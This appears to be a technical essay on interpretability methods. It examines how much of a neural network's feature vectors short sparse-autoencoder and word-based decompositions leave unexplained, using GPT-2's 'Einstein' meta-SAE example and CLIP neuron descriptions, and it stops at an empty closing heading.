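# Truncated sparse decompositions: what is lost when a learned feature is described by a few leading terms

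## Writing a feature as a short sum and measuring what is left out

A truncated sparse decomposition approximates a vector inside a neural network as a weighted sum of a few named directions, keeping only the leading terms. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, use such sums to describe a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers in words. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) splits a language model's direction for "Einstein" into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

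The residual is the original vector minus the short sum. It can be a small part of the vector or most of it, and the list of named terms doesn't show which. The list therefore needs a measure of how much the sum leaves out. Several measures are available, and they can give very different results for the same fit.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which its layers revise in turn. The vector at one point in this process, for a given input, is called an activation. It has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still often used in experiments, and several thousand in larger models.

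Single entries of an activation vector rarely have a clean meaning, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". They usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and that the property is more strongly present the further an activation points along that direction. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

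A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call superposition in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The overlap causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up other features whose directions overlap with it, but interference is rare when few features are active at once.

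To take such an activation apart, one needs more candidate directions than there are dimensions. A set of candidates is a dictionary. Some dictionaries consist of the vectors that a model assigns to ordinary words. Most of the ones in recent work come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a release of several hundred SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, write it in two lines. For an activation x with n entries and a dictionary of M directions, M being much larger than n:

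f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets nearly all of the M results to zero, which gives a list of non-negative weights f(x). The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each column of W_dec by its weight, sums the results and adds a fixed offset. Each column is called a decoder direction, and the learned unit it belongs to is called a latent. Lieberum and colleagues chose that word to distinguish the learned units from the features that the network itself may use, because a latent need not match any of them.

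Designs differ mostly in σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, while the JumpReLU SAEs of *Gemma Scope* zero every value below a threshold that each latent learns for itself. Training then minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first part is the squared length of the residual and the second is a price λ for every non-zero weight. The average number of non-zero weights per token goes by the name L0. A higher price buys a shorter sum and a larger residual, so some residual is there by design.

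### How a fit picks its terms

An SAE's encoder picks all its terms at once, but it learned to do so on ordinary activations. Researchers often want to explain other kinds of vectors, such as a steering vector, which people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, or a decoder direction from another SAE. They can still keep the dictionary and search it for a good short sum instead of using the encoder.

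Finding the best sum of k terms is hard in general. Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues (2006), in *Denoising by Sparse Approximation*, point out that merely deciding whether some k-term sum comes within a given distance of the target is an NP-complete problem, so no fast method is known that always works. The usual shortcut is matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, who built an SAE around it, lay out the steps. With every dictionary direction scaled to length one:

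1. Set the residual equal to the vector (minus the offset, if there is one).
2. Take the inner product of the residual with every direction in the dictionary, and pick the direction with the largest.
3. Add that direction to the sum, with the inner product as its weight, and subtract the same amount from the residual.
4. Go back to step 2 until the sum has k terms.

(A variant in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) ranks directions by the absolute value of the inner product, so a direction can also enter with a negative weight.)

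After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just picked. It is also shorter than before, unless every direction in the dictionary was already perpendicular to it. The researcher can therefore stop after any step and have a valid answer, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) counts being able to change the number of terms after training as an advantage. But the procedure doesn't determine the right number of terms, so the researcher has to choose whether to use, for example, four or sixteen.

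A small residual also doesn't prove that the chosen directions are the right ones. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic benchmark with known features, on which matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed their inputs well but identified the features poorly. The encoders had lowered their reconstruction error by using interference between the true directions.

### Two cuts: the fit and the display

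The fit stops after k terms, but many papers print fewer than k, often because a figure has room for only a handful of labels. The fitted terms are those the approximation uses, and the displayed terms are those the paper prints. A score for the fitted terms overstates how much of the vector the displayed terms cover, and readers will easily mistake it for a score of the displayed terms when it appears beside the printed list.

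Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs use between 35 and 44 latents per token on average. A figure that shows only the top five for a token therefore typically leaves out thirty or more terms of the reconstruction, in addition to the residual.

### Explained variance, FVU and cosine

For a single vector v and its approximation v̂, the simplest measure of what is missing is the squared length of the residual as a share of the squared length of the vector, ‖v − v̂‖² / ‖v‖². Over a dataset the usual version first subtracts the mean activation μ, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

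FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

Explained variance is one minus FVU. On this scale, an approximation that returns the dataset mean for every input scores zero.

Subtracting the mean can greatly change the measured fraction explained. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of squared length 4 and an individual part of squared length 1, which is perpendicular to the common vector and averages to zero across inputs. An approximation that always returns the common vector loses all the information that distinguishes one input from another. It still explains 80% of the squared length if the mean is not subtracted, but 0% of the variance if it is.

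Even the centred version is defined in more than one way. In a series of forum comments, Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noted that SAELens and SAEBench, two widely used software packages for SAEs, computed the ratio for each activation separately and then averaged the ratios. The formula above averages first and then divides. The per-activation version gives more weight to activations close to the mean. Heimersheim noticed the difference while checking how well simple clustering does against SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The same clustering of one layer scored 0.804 in the original computation and 0.720 in the corrected one. Heimersheim also found the two definitions roughly proportional for a given layer, so the ranking of SAEs within one study is probably the same under both. But a gap between 80% in one paper and 75% in another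 may be due only to the different definitions.

Other papers report cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between v and v̂. For a least-squares fit, in which the weights are those that make the residual as short as possible, this is the same information in another form. The residual is then perpendicular to v̂, so by Pythagoras

‖v‖² = ‖v̂‖² + ‖v − v̂‖²

With least-squares weights, the cosine between v and v̂ equals ‖v̂‖ / ‖v‖, so its square is the share of v's squared length that the fit explains, without centring. A cosine of 0.9 means 81% explained, and 0.7 means 49%. If the weights are not the least-squares ones (and an SAE encoder's generally are not), the squared cosine is only an upper bound on the explained share. It is the share that the fit would explain if it were rescaled to the best overall length.

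### Why the shares of overlapping terms do not add up

If the directions are perpendicular, the explained share can be divided among terms such as "science" and "German". Each term's share is its squared weight over the squared length of the vector, and the shares add up to the total. In superposition the directions overlap, so the explained share generally can't be divided this way.

If two unit directions a and b have a cosine of 0.8 between them, and a unit vector v lies exactly halfway between them, then v has a cosine of about 0.95 with each direction. Each direction alone therefore explains 90% of v. Together they explain 100%, so the individual shares can't be added to get the total. The squared weights in the exact sum don't add up to the total either, because they are only 28% each and the other 44% comes from a cross term that belongs to both directions.

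The credit matching pursuit gives each direction depends on the order in which it picks them. Suppose it picks a first and captures 90%. The residual has only a small component along b, so the second pick adds 3.6%, and the two-term sum captures 93.6% even though the same two directions could reproduce v perfectly. (A refinement, orthogonal matching pursuit, refits all the weights after each pick and would reach 100%.) Here b appears to contribute little, as a would if b had been picked first.

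An encoder that picks both directions at once and weights each by its inner product with v does worse, because it adds nearly the same thing twice. The sum overshoots to 1.8 times v and explains 36%, far less than either direction alone. A trained encoder can learn smaller weights to compensate, but the effect still appears in practice. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time. Latents whose cosine with every existing decoder direction was below about 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and more similar ones tended to make it worse.

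### An example: 61% of the length, 25% of the effect

So far we have measured only the length of the residual, but a vector's effect on the network depends on the weights of the later components that take it as input. A term's attribution is its calculated contribution to a later component. In the simplest case, the later component takes the inner product of the activation with a weight vector u, so a term with weight c and direction d contributes c times the inner product of d and u. Shi and colleagues give this form for latents in different layers, but note that it holds the model's attention patterns fixed and does not determine whether the later latent fires.

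Attributions of this kind add up even when the terms overlap, because the inner product is linear. They are also signed. A term can lower the later component, so shares of the total can be negative or above 100%.

A vector of length one can be built from forty-two mutually perpendicular directions, three with coefficients 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 and the other thirty-nine with coefficient 0.1 each. The leading three terms explain 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.61, or 61%, of the squared length, and their sum has a cosine of 0.78 with the full vector. If a later component reads all forty-two directions with the same positive weight, its total input is proportional to the sum of the coefficients. The leading three contribute 1.3 to that sum and the tail contributes 3.9, so the leading three supply 25% of the input.

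| Terms kept | Share of squared length | Cosine | Share of an equal-weight readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.60 | 12% |
| 3 | 61% | 0.78 | 25% |
| 12 | 70% | 0.84 | 42% |
| 22 | 80% | 0.89 | 62% |
| 42 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |

This is because squaring shrinks small numbers much more than large ones. A term of 0.1 has a sixth of the weight of a term of 0.6, but its square is a thirty-sixth as large. The row for twelve terms also shows both cuts. A paper that fits twelve terms and displays three could truthfully report 70% beside a list of three that covers 61% of the squared length and a quarter of the effect.

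Equal positive weights are an unfavourable case, chosen to make the point. If the later component's weight for each direction were drawn independently around zero, the leading three terms would supply, on average, 61% of its squared input, and explained variance would be the right guide. If the component had a nonzero weight only for the first direction, the first term would supply all of its input. The leading terms can also be a worse guide than the 25% case suggests. If the weights on all thirty-nine small terms are made negative, the total is 1.3 − 3.9 = −2.6, so the leading three terms alone give the wrong sign. But a trained network's weights are not random draws, and one has to measure which of these cases holds for a given vector.

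### Measuring the damage to the model

The direct test of an approximation is to replace the activation with its reconstruction while the model runs, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Lieberum and colleagues use the plain increase in loss as their main measure of quality and FVU as a secondary one. They found that FVU was roughly comparable whether the SAE sat on the residual stream (the running sum that carries information from layer to layer) or on the output of a single sublayer, but the increase in loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. They conjecture that a sublayer adds only a small part of that running sum, so even a large relative error in its output is a small error for the rest of the network.

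A dictionary can also make the opposite error and use many latents to represent variance that hardly affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the region around one high-variance direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output, with some downstream activations as an additional target, used two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's predictions.

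Many papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_original)

Here L_original is the loss of the untouched model, L_spliced is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and L_ablated is the loss with the activation set either to zero or to its mean. Setting it to zero usually does more damage, which makes any reconstruction look better by comparison. Leask and colleagues report both versions for the same SAEs. Their smallest SAE, with 768 latents, recovers 91.5% of the loss measured against zero and 87.6% measured against the mean, so the unrecovered share rises from 8.5% to 12.4%. Their largest, with 98,304 latents, recovers 98.0% and 97.0%.

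High percentages are easy to reach here because ablating a layer does so much damage that the denominator is huge. If ablation raises the loss from 3 to 10, a reconstruction that recovers 95% still leaves the model at 3.35, which for a language model is a serious loss of ability. The percentage also summarises the behaviour as a whole, so we can't tell from it what information was in the residual.

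Attribution graphs, which map contributions through a whole model, provide another measure of the unexplained share. They represent the residual as separate "error nodes" and measure its share by paths of influence rather than by squared length or loss. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such unexplained fractions as interchangeable.

### What chance alone would explain

Any vector has a best match in a large dictionary, so before interpreting a match, one should know how good the best match would be for a vector unrelated to the dictionary.

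Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, derives the answer for a single term, in the course of asking how close a neuron's random starting weights lie to the patterns it has to learn. In d dimensions, each coordinate of a random unit vector behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with variance 1/d. The overlap of a random direction with a fixed one is one such coordinate. Among N random directions, the largest overlap is therefore the largest of N normal draws, which for large N is about √(2 ln N / d). Square it, and the best of N random directions explains a share of roughly

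2 ln(N) / d

of an unrelated vector. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions this is 2.5%. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.5%. (The formula is a limit for large N and runs a little high at these sizes. Allowing negative weights turns N into 2N, which hardly matters inside a logarithm.) Quadrupling the dictionary adds little, while halving the dimension doubles the figure.

Even for noise, the share explained can grow quickly as terms are added. Fletcher and colleagues proved a limit on how well any dictionary of a given size can fit pure Gaussian noise with a given number of terms. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, a fit can explain on average at most 3.5% of the noise with one term, 12% with four and 35% with sixteen. In their simulations, which used far fewer dimensions, the actual error followed the limit fairly well. So a sixteen-term fit that explains a quarter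 of a vector in a model the size of GPT-2 small is hardly better than a fit to noise. In 4,096 dimensions, with 65,536 directions, the limit for sixteen terms is about 9%, so a fit that explains a quarter would be well above it.

Passing this test is necessary but shows little, because real activations cluster, unlike Gaussian noise, and any method that captures the clusters will score well. Heimersheim replaced each activation with the nearest of several thousand cluster centres, in effect a sum with a single term, and explained 72 to 87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M. That was comparable to the plainer SAEs on those layers, which used many latents per token, and below the better ones, which often passed 90%. Heimersheim took the result as evidence neither for nor against SAEs, which seems right, but it does mean that an explained variance of 80% is not by itself evidence that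 activations are sums of sparse features.

Even when data are built as sums of known directions, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well with the wrong directions. Shi and colleagues report a test in which Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on the mixtures. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

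## The "Einstein" feature split into a few simpler features

The description of "Einstein" as science, fame, German and so on comes from a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in a forum post, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*. Leask and colleagues, largely the same group, gave a fuller account the next year. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of a finished SAE, without any text, and learns to rebuild each direction from a few entries of a much smaller dictionary.

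The finished SAE has 49,152 latents and works on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8, so the meta-SAE was trained on 49,152 decoder directions, each a vector of 768 numbers. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and uses an average of four per vector. It keeps the largest weights across a whole batch of vectors, so one vector can get six and another two. Leask and colleagues report that the meta-SAE explains 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. They conclude that SAE latents are often not atomic, meaning that they have smaller components.

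### From six parts to three

Leask and colleagues list six parts for the "Einstein" feature in a table, but their abstract mentions only "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Levinson (2026) repeats the example in *MetaSAEs* with the same three parts and doesn't mention that there were others.

The three in the abstract are not even the three largest. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues give the weight of each part, and astronomy has a larger one than German:

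| Part | Weight | Squared weight | In the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 9.6% | yes |
| Famous people | 0.30 | 9.0% | yes |
| Space and astronomy | 0.25 | 6.3% | no |
| German | 0.21 | 4.4% | yes |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | 4.0% | no |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | 3.6% | no |

The abstract leaves out the parts that fit a definition of Einstein least well, which are electricity and the capital E. Einstein is not best known for electricity, and Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues suggest that it appears because relativity and quantum mechanics are rarer concepts. The capital E describes only how his name is spelled. Other entries in the paper's table have even odder parts, such as references to Ireland for "rugby" and Californian cities for "Android operating system".

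Neither the paper nor the post says how much of Einstein's direction the parts explain, and the weights alone aren't enough to work it out. If all the directions have length one, the six parts are perpendicular, and each weight is an inner product, then the six explain 37% of Einstein's direction and the abstract's three explain 23%. But if the six parts instead overlap with an average cosine of only 0.1, and the weights come from a least-squares fit, the six explain about 55%. So Einstein could be a typical case or much worse than typical.

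### How much 55% is

The decoder directions share a great deal of structure. The formula for the best match in a random dictionary predicts that one pick from 2,304 directions in 768 dimensions would explain about 2% of an unrelated vector, so four picks would explain roughly 8%. Fletcher and colleagues' limit for noise is about 10% at these sizes. The meta-SAE has an advantage over a random dictionary because its directions were trained on the same 49,152 vectors on which it is scored. But each meta-latent is used for about 85 of those vectors on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), which leaves little room for fitting the peculiarities of any one of them.

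The meta-latents leave the other 45% of the variance unexplained. The typical residual is therefore about two-thirds as long as the original direction, measured from the mean of all directions, since the square root of 0.445 is 0.67. Some meta-latents may also capture a mix of what the others miss. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues found that the most frequent meta-latent, active on 2% of all SAE latents, had no clear meaning, and they guessed that it might be an average of whatever the other meta-latents explained badly.

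The 55% is also an average over latents, not over text. A commenter on the post pointed out that the meta-SAE is trained on every decoder direction equally often, however often its latent fires. A latent for a rare phrase therefore counts as much toward the score as one active in every other sentence.

### A matching test for the named parts

Leask and colleagues used a multiple-choice test to check that meta-latents describe the SAE latents they make up. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, first described each SAE latent from texts that activate it. It then described each meta-latent by what the SAE latents using it had in common. For each question, it was given the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one SAE latent and picked that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

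This is good evidence that the parts are distinctive, but it barely tests how complete they are. The four wrong options were random latents, so one relevant part is often enough to identify the right answer. Someone told only "German" could pick Einstein from a list whose other entries were, say, semicolons, cooking verbs, basketball and the word "although". The score would hardly change if the parts covered 20% of the direction instead of 55%. A harder test would use near neighbours as the wrong options. The same SAE has latents for Edison and for "famous scientists and philosophers", with cosines of 0.47 and 0.49 to Einstein, and "science" plus "famous people" does not distinguish among the three.

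Automated descriptions are weak evidence to begin with, and the test also has some leakage. The model wrote each meta-latent's description from a set of SAE latents that included the one it later had to identify. This probably matters little for a typical meta-latent, which has dozens of latents behind it, but it could make the answer easy for rarely used meta-latents.

### Swapping in an ordinary dictionary

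The meta-latents are much like the latents of an ordinary small SAE trained on GPT-2's activations. Many have no close match (a cosine above 0.7) among the 49,152 latents the meta-SAE was trained to decompose, but often have one in an SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced every direction in the meta-SAE's dictionary with the most similar direction from ordinary SAEs and retrained only the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

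Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues take this as support for the view that the latents of large SAEs are compositions of the latents of small ones. It also means there is no particular reason to consider meta-latents more basic. They would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of a normal SAE of the same size.

Two dictionaries that reconstruct almost equally well can group the latents differently. The post compares two ways of linking the 49,152 latents. One joins latents that share a meta-latent, and the other joins latents that are similar to the same latent in the 3,072-latent SAE. When both methods made the same number of links, they had only about 29% of them in common. So which latents count as related to the Einstein latent depends considerably on the method.

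### The case that latents are not atomic

The claim that latents are not independent basic units doesn't require a complete decomposition. If they were, a small dictionary could capture little shared structure among them, and four terms would explain about a tenth of each direction, but they explain more than half.

We should also expect this from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and describe the same square with one. The penalty on active latents favours the second solution, even though the network has only six features. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, they found, as expected, latents in the larger ones that were similar to several latents in a smaller one.

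A commenter on the post objected that one could train a lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE, by throwing away rare properties. A co-author replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so a meta-SAE would have nothing to find. This seems right, and the gap between 10% and 55% is the evidence that this SAE's features did have such structure. But the reply sets a very demanding standard for calling a feature "atomic". Einstein was a German physicist, and a network that represents him in a way that helps it predict text about physics and Germany would fail that standard for good reasons.

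Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues also tested the meta-latents by using them to edit what GPT-2 says about Tokyo. GPT-2's SAE has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris. When they switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent, all four attributes they checked changed. The model placed Tokyo in France and in Europe, and gave its language as French and its currency as the euro. They then rebuilt the Tokyo direction from its four meta-latents, removed three of them ("city references", "names starting with T" and "references to Japan"), added one from Paris ("features of Romance-language words") and rescaled the result. This changed the language to French and the currency to the euro, but the model still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

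That is finer control than the whole latents allowed, but it fits the labels badly. After the edit, the only Tokyo meta-latent left in the direction was one for suffixes like "-yo". The model still preferred Japan to France, though Japan's lead in log-probability fell from 5.8 to 1.0. That preference probably comes from the rest of the activation, which the edit didn't change, rather than from the suffix meta-latent. Another edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a meta-latent for the letters "-us", which the paper considers an unsatisfactory explanation. Trying all combinations of the two cities' meta-latents produced four of the fifteen possible changes to the four attributes. No combination changed the country without also changing the language and the currency.

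### Is Einstein the sum of these parts?

Scientist, Germany and fame describe Max Planck as well as Einstein, and among the full six terms, only the capital E picks out Einstein. A reader of the abstract could still easily take away the stronger claim that, to GPT-2, Einstein is a scientist plus Germany plus fame.

This happens because a meta-SAE has a small dictionary, and a direction gets a place in it by being useful for many latents, about 85 on average. Whatever is peculiar to Einstein therefore almost certainly ends up in the residual. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues write in the post that the residual "may represent something unique about Einstein, or it may also be decomposable". For most uses of an Einstein feature, what matters is the part that distinguishes Einstein from other German physicists.

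The list of parts also depends on what else is in the training data. The same group trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of eight SAEs of different sizes. A broad latent for the word "talk" had a single part, "talking/speaking". In an SAE twice as large, that latent had split into seven, most of which had the same part plus one or two more, such as "verbs in imperative" for "talk" at the start of a sentence. The group suspects that "talking/speaking" became a part largely because similar latents recur in several of the eight SAEs and so appear often in the training data. They also note that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again, so the Einstein latent's only part would be Einstein itself.

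The geometry also doesn't distinguish a feature's parts from features that are merely related to it. In the same SAE, the latent for mentions of "physics" has a cosine of 0.50 with Einstein, so by itself it explains a quarter of Einstein's direction. Edison, with a cosine of 0.47, explains about a fifth. These figures don't mean that Einstein is made of physics and Edison in those proportions. Vectors for related things point in similar directions, and any method that looks for shared directions will find them whether or not the network builds one from the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) describes the meta-SAE result as a split into "more specific features", but Einstein's parts are all broader than Einstein.

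Even if the parts summed exactly to the original feature, that wouldn't show what the parts do. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later layers can make the effects of two features reinforce or suppress each other, so adding their directions isn't the same as adding their effects. It proposes a test that keeps or removes subsets of features, holds the rest of the activation fixed and measures the model's response each time. The Tokyo edits are a small step towards such a test, but they weren't compared with the separate effect of each part.

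*Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, an informal study posted to a forum in September 2024, tested latents from a *Gemma Scope* SAE on text inputs. It used ChatGPT to name five components for each latent and write three phrases per component that should activate it. About 35% of the latents responded to all their components. Around a third never responded, often because ChatGPT had described a character, such as a curly brace, instead of typing it. Some responded to only part of their label. For example, a latent for the history and politics of Denmark fired mostly on war, especially the German occupation. The method is too noisy to estimate how many latents are composite, but it suggests that a plausible list of components is easy to write and often fails to predict when the latent fires.

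### Explained share as a measure of shared structure

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) later uses the same measure for a different purpose. It treats the variance a meta-SAE explains as a "proxy for shared information" between latents, so a lower score is better. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first few thousand latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must each larger group that includes them, up to the full dictionary. The early latents therefore have to stay general. An ordinary SAE may drop its latent for punctuation marks once it has one for commas, and the comma latent's direction then has to include the punctuation direction. If the SAE keeps the punctuation latent and it fires alongside the comma latent, the comma latent doesn't need to include that direction.

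Their meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions in the largest ordinary SAE they compared and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE. The gap grew with dictionary size. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72% for ordinary SAEs in their main comparison, at 40 active latents per token.

The 55% here matches the figure for GPT-2 only by coincidence. The meta-SAE in the Matryoshka experiment was a quarter the size of the SAE it decomposed, while the one for GPT-2 was about a twentieth, and the two models' activations have different dimensions. The comparison within the Matryoshka experiment is sound because both SAEs were tested the same way. The 42% is still far above chance, so the Matryoshka latents also share considerable structure. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)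 likewise cites the large share explained by meta-SAEs as a sign that standard SAEs have many redundant and composite features.

If shared structure is a fault, one can train against it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, push decoder directions towards being perpendicular. Levinson instead trains the SAE and a meta-SAE together, in alternating steps, and penalises the SAE for every direction w that the meta-SAE can rebuild well. With ŵ as the meta-SAE's reconstruction, the penalty for one latent is

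exp(−‖w − ŵ‖² / σ²)

which is close to one when the residual is small and falls towards zero as it grows. The constant σ² sets how fast it falls. This formula needs the size of the residual for each latent separately, which is the figure missing from the Einstein example, and it takes one line of code to compute.

On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5%. A language model's score for how well descriptions of the latents predict their activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where zero is chance and one is perfect. The SAE's reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, and the damage to the model's next-token loss rose from 2.5% to 3.1%. The gains were modest, and only 51.6% of latents scored better than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. The strongest penalty increased the correlations. In Levinson's leading example, one latent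 for the word "too" became two, for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.68 and 0.17, both below the original's 0.73. Levinson also concedes that Einstein "may still be a good use of a dictionary element", and that too strong a penalty pushes directions apart even where their similarity reflects something real in the data.

### A theory in which atoms exist

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) dispute the idea that larger SAEs only split features more finely. They assume that a network builds its representations from a fixed set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and prove that under certain conditions this set is unique. An SAE too small to hold them all should then recover the most common ones, and a larger SAE should keep those and add more. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072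 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. In some hierarchies, such as places or species, the general feature faded as the SAE grew and came back when it grew further. If GPT-2 behaves the same way, a large enough SAE with the right number of active terms would have latents for both "German" and "Einstein".

Under that definition, a feature can be atomic even if its direction overlaps heavily with others, but no small group of atomic directions can nearly cancel when added with suitable weights. If Einstein's direction were exactly the sum of six others, subtracting those six would leave nothing, so the seven could not all be atomic. But the residual is two-thirds as long as Einstein's direction, so they could be. Whether Einstein is a compound of the named parts or a separate feature that resembles them would therefore depend on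 the 45% that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained.

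## CLIP images and neurons described by a few words

The parts of the "Einstein" feature came from a learned dictionary, so a language model had to interpret each part afterwards. For CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, researchers can make the dictionary out of words instead. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on captioned images so that an image's vector has a high cosine similarity with its caption's vector. Image and text vectors share one space, so the vector for "butterfly" can be a term in a sum that describes an image.

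The shared space also allows "zero-shot" classification, which needs no further training. One encodes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Researchers who replace part of CLIP with a short sum of word vectors usually check whether zero-shot accuracy is preserved. It often is, even when the sum approximates the original vector poorly.

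### From a neuron to four words

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes neurons, the single hidden units of CLIP's image encoder, with a few words each. Neuron 4 gets "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", and neuron 2914 gets "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". Reducing a neuron to such a list takes four steps, each of which leaves something out.

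The first step is to isolate the neuron's second-order effect, which runs from the neuron through the later attention heads (the components that move information between image patches) and from there straight to the output. The neuron's direct contribution to the output is negligible, and its total ("indirect") effect is hard to measure because other parts of the model compensate when the neuron is removed. The second-order effect is a sum over heads and patches, where each term is the neuron's activation multiplied by the attention that the patch receives and by a fixed vector that depends only on the model's weights. This leaves out the neuron's influence on where the heads attend and on other neurons.

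Replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to 29.6%. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, measured 61.9% for an intact CLIP model of this type. Replacing the indirect effects lowered accuracy only to 52.3%, because later layers could then compensate.

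A neuron's second-order effect is a different vector for each image, so the next simplification reduces it to a single direction. The effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images. Gandelsman and colleagues took the images on which it is largest and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the effects vary most. In layer 9 this component explains 48.2% of the variance, compared with 11.0% for the indirect effect. They then replaced every neuron's effect in a layer with its average plus a multiple of this direction. Accuracy hardly dropped, although more than half of the variance was gone. However, the rest of the model stays intact in this test, so accuracy falls only to 29.6% even when these neurons carry no information about the image.

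The third cut replaces the direction with a weighted sum of 4 to 128 texts, which orthogonal matching pursuit picks from a pool. The pool was the 10,000 most common English words, the 30,000 most common, or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. With few texts, the descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words, but the difference disappeared as the number of texts grew. At 128 texts, accuracy approached that of the original model.

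Finally, they print the top four of the 128 texts, with the sign of each weight but not its size.

| What they keep | What they report |
|---|---|
| The route through later attention heads | Removing it for layer 9 lowers accuracy to 29.6% |
| One direction per neuron | 48.2% of the variance, almost no loss of accuracy |
| 128 texts per direction | Close to the original accuracy |
| The four texts in print | No accuracy for these four alone |

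The accuracy of a four-text fit can't be used to fill in the last row, because the weights change with every refit. The four largest terms of a 128-term sum may therefore not be the first four that orthogonal matching pursuit picked.

### How well 128 words fit any direction

This CLIP model's shared space has 512 dimensions. The best of 30,000 directions explains about 4% of an arbitrary vector, according to the formula for the best match in a random dictionary. If each further pick explained 4% of the remainder, 128 picks would leave 0.5% unexplained.

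This estimate is rough, because the best candidates are picked first, so later picks should do worse, and because word vectors are more alike than random directions. But even if each pick captured only 2% of what remained, the sum of 128 would explain 92%. A direction with no meaning would probably pass the 128-text test too. That would also explain why single words caught up with full descriptions in the larger sums, since with so many terms the contents of the dictionary hardly matter.

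So the accuracy at 128 texts is evidence that the pool can reproduce the direction, but not that the four printed words describe it. By the same estimate, the best four words would explain about 15% of an arbitrary direction. Supporting the printed list would require comparing the share of the direction that those four words explain with the share that four words explain of a random direction. Both are easy to compute once the fit exists.

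### Other evidence for the words

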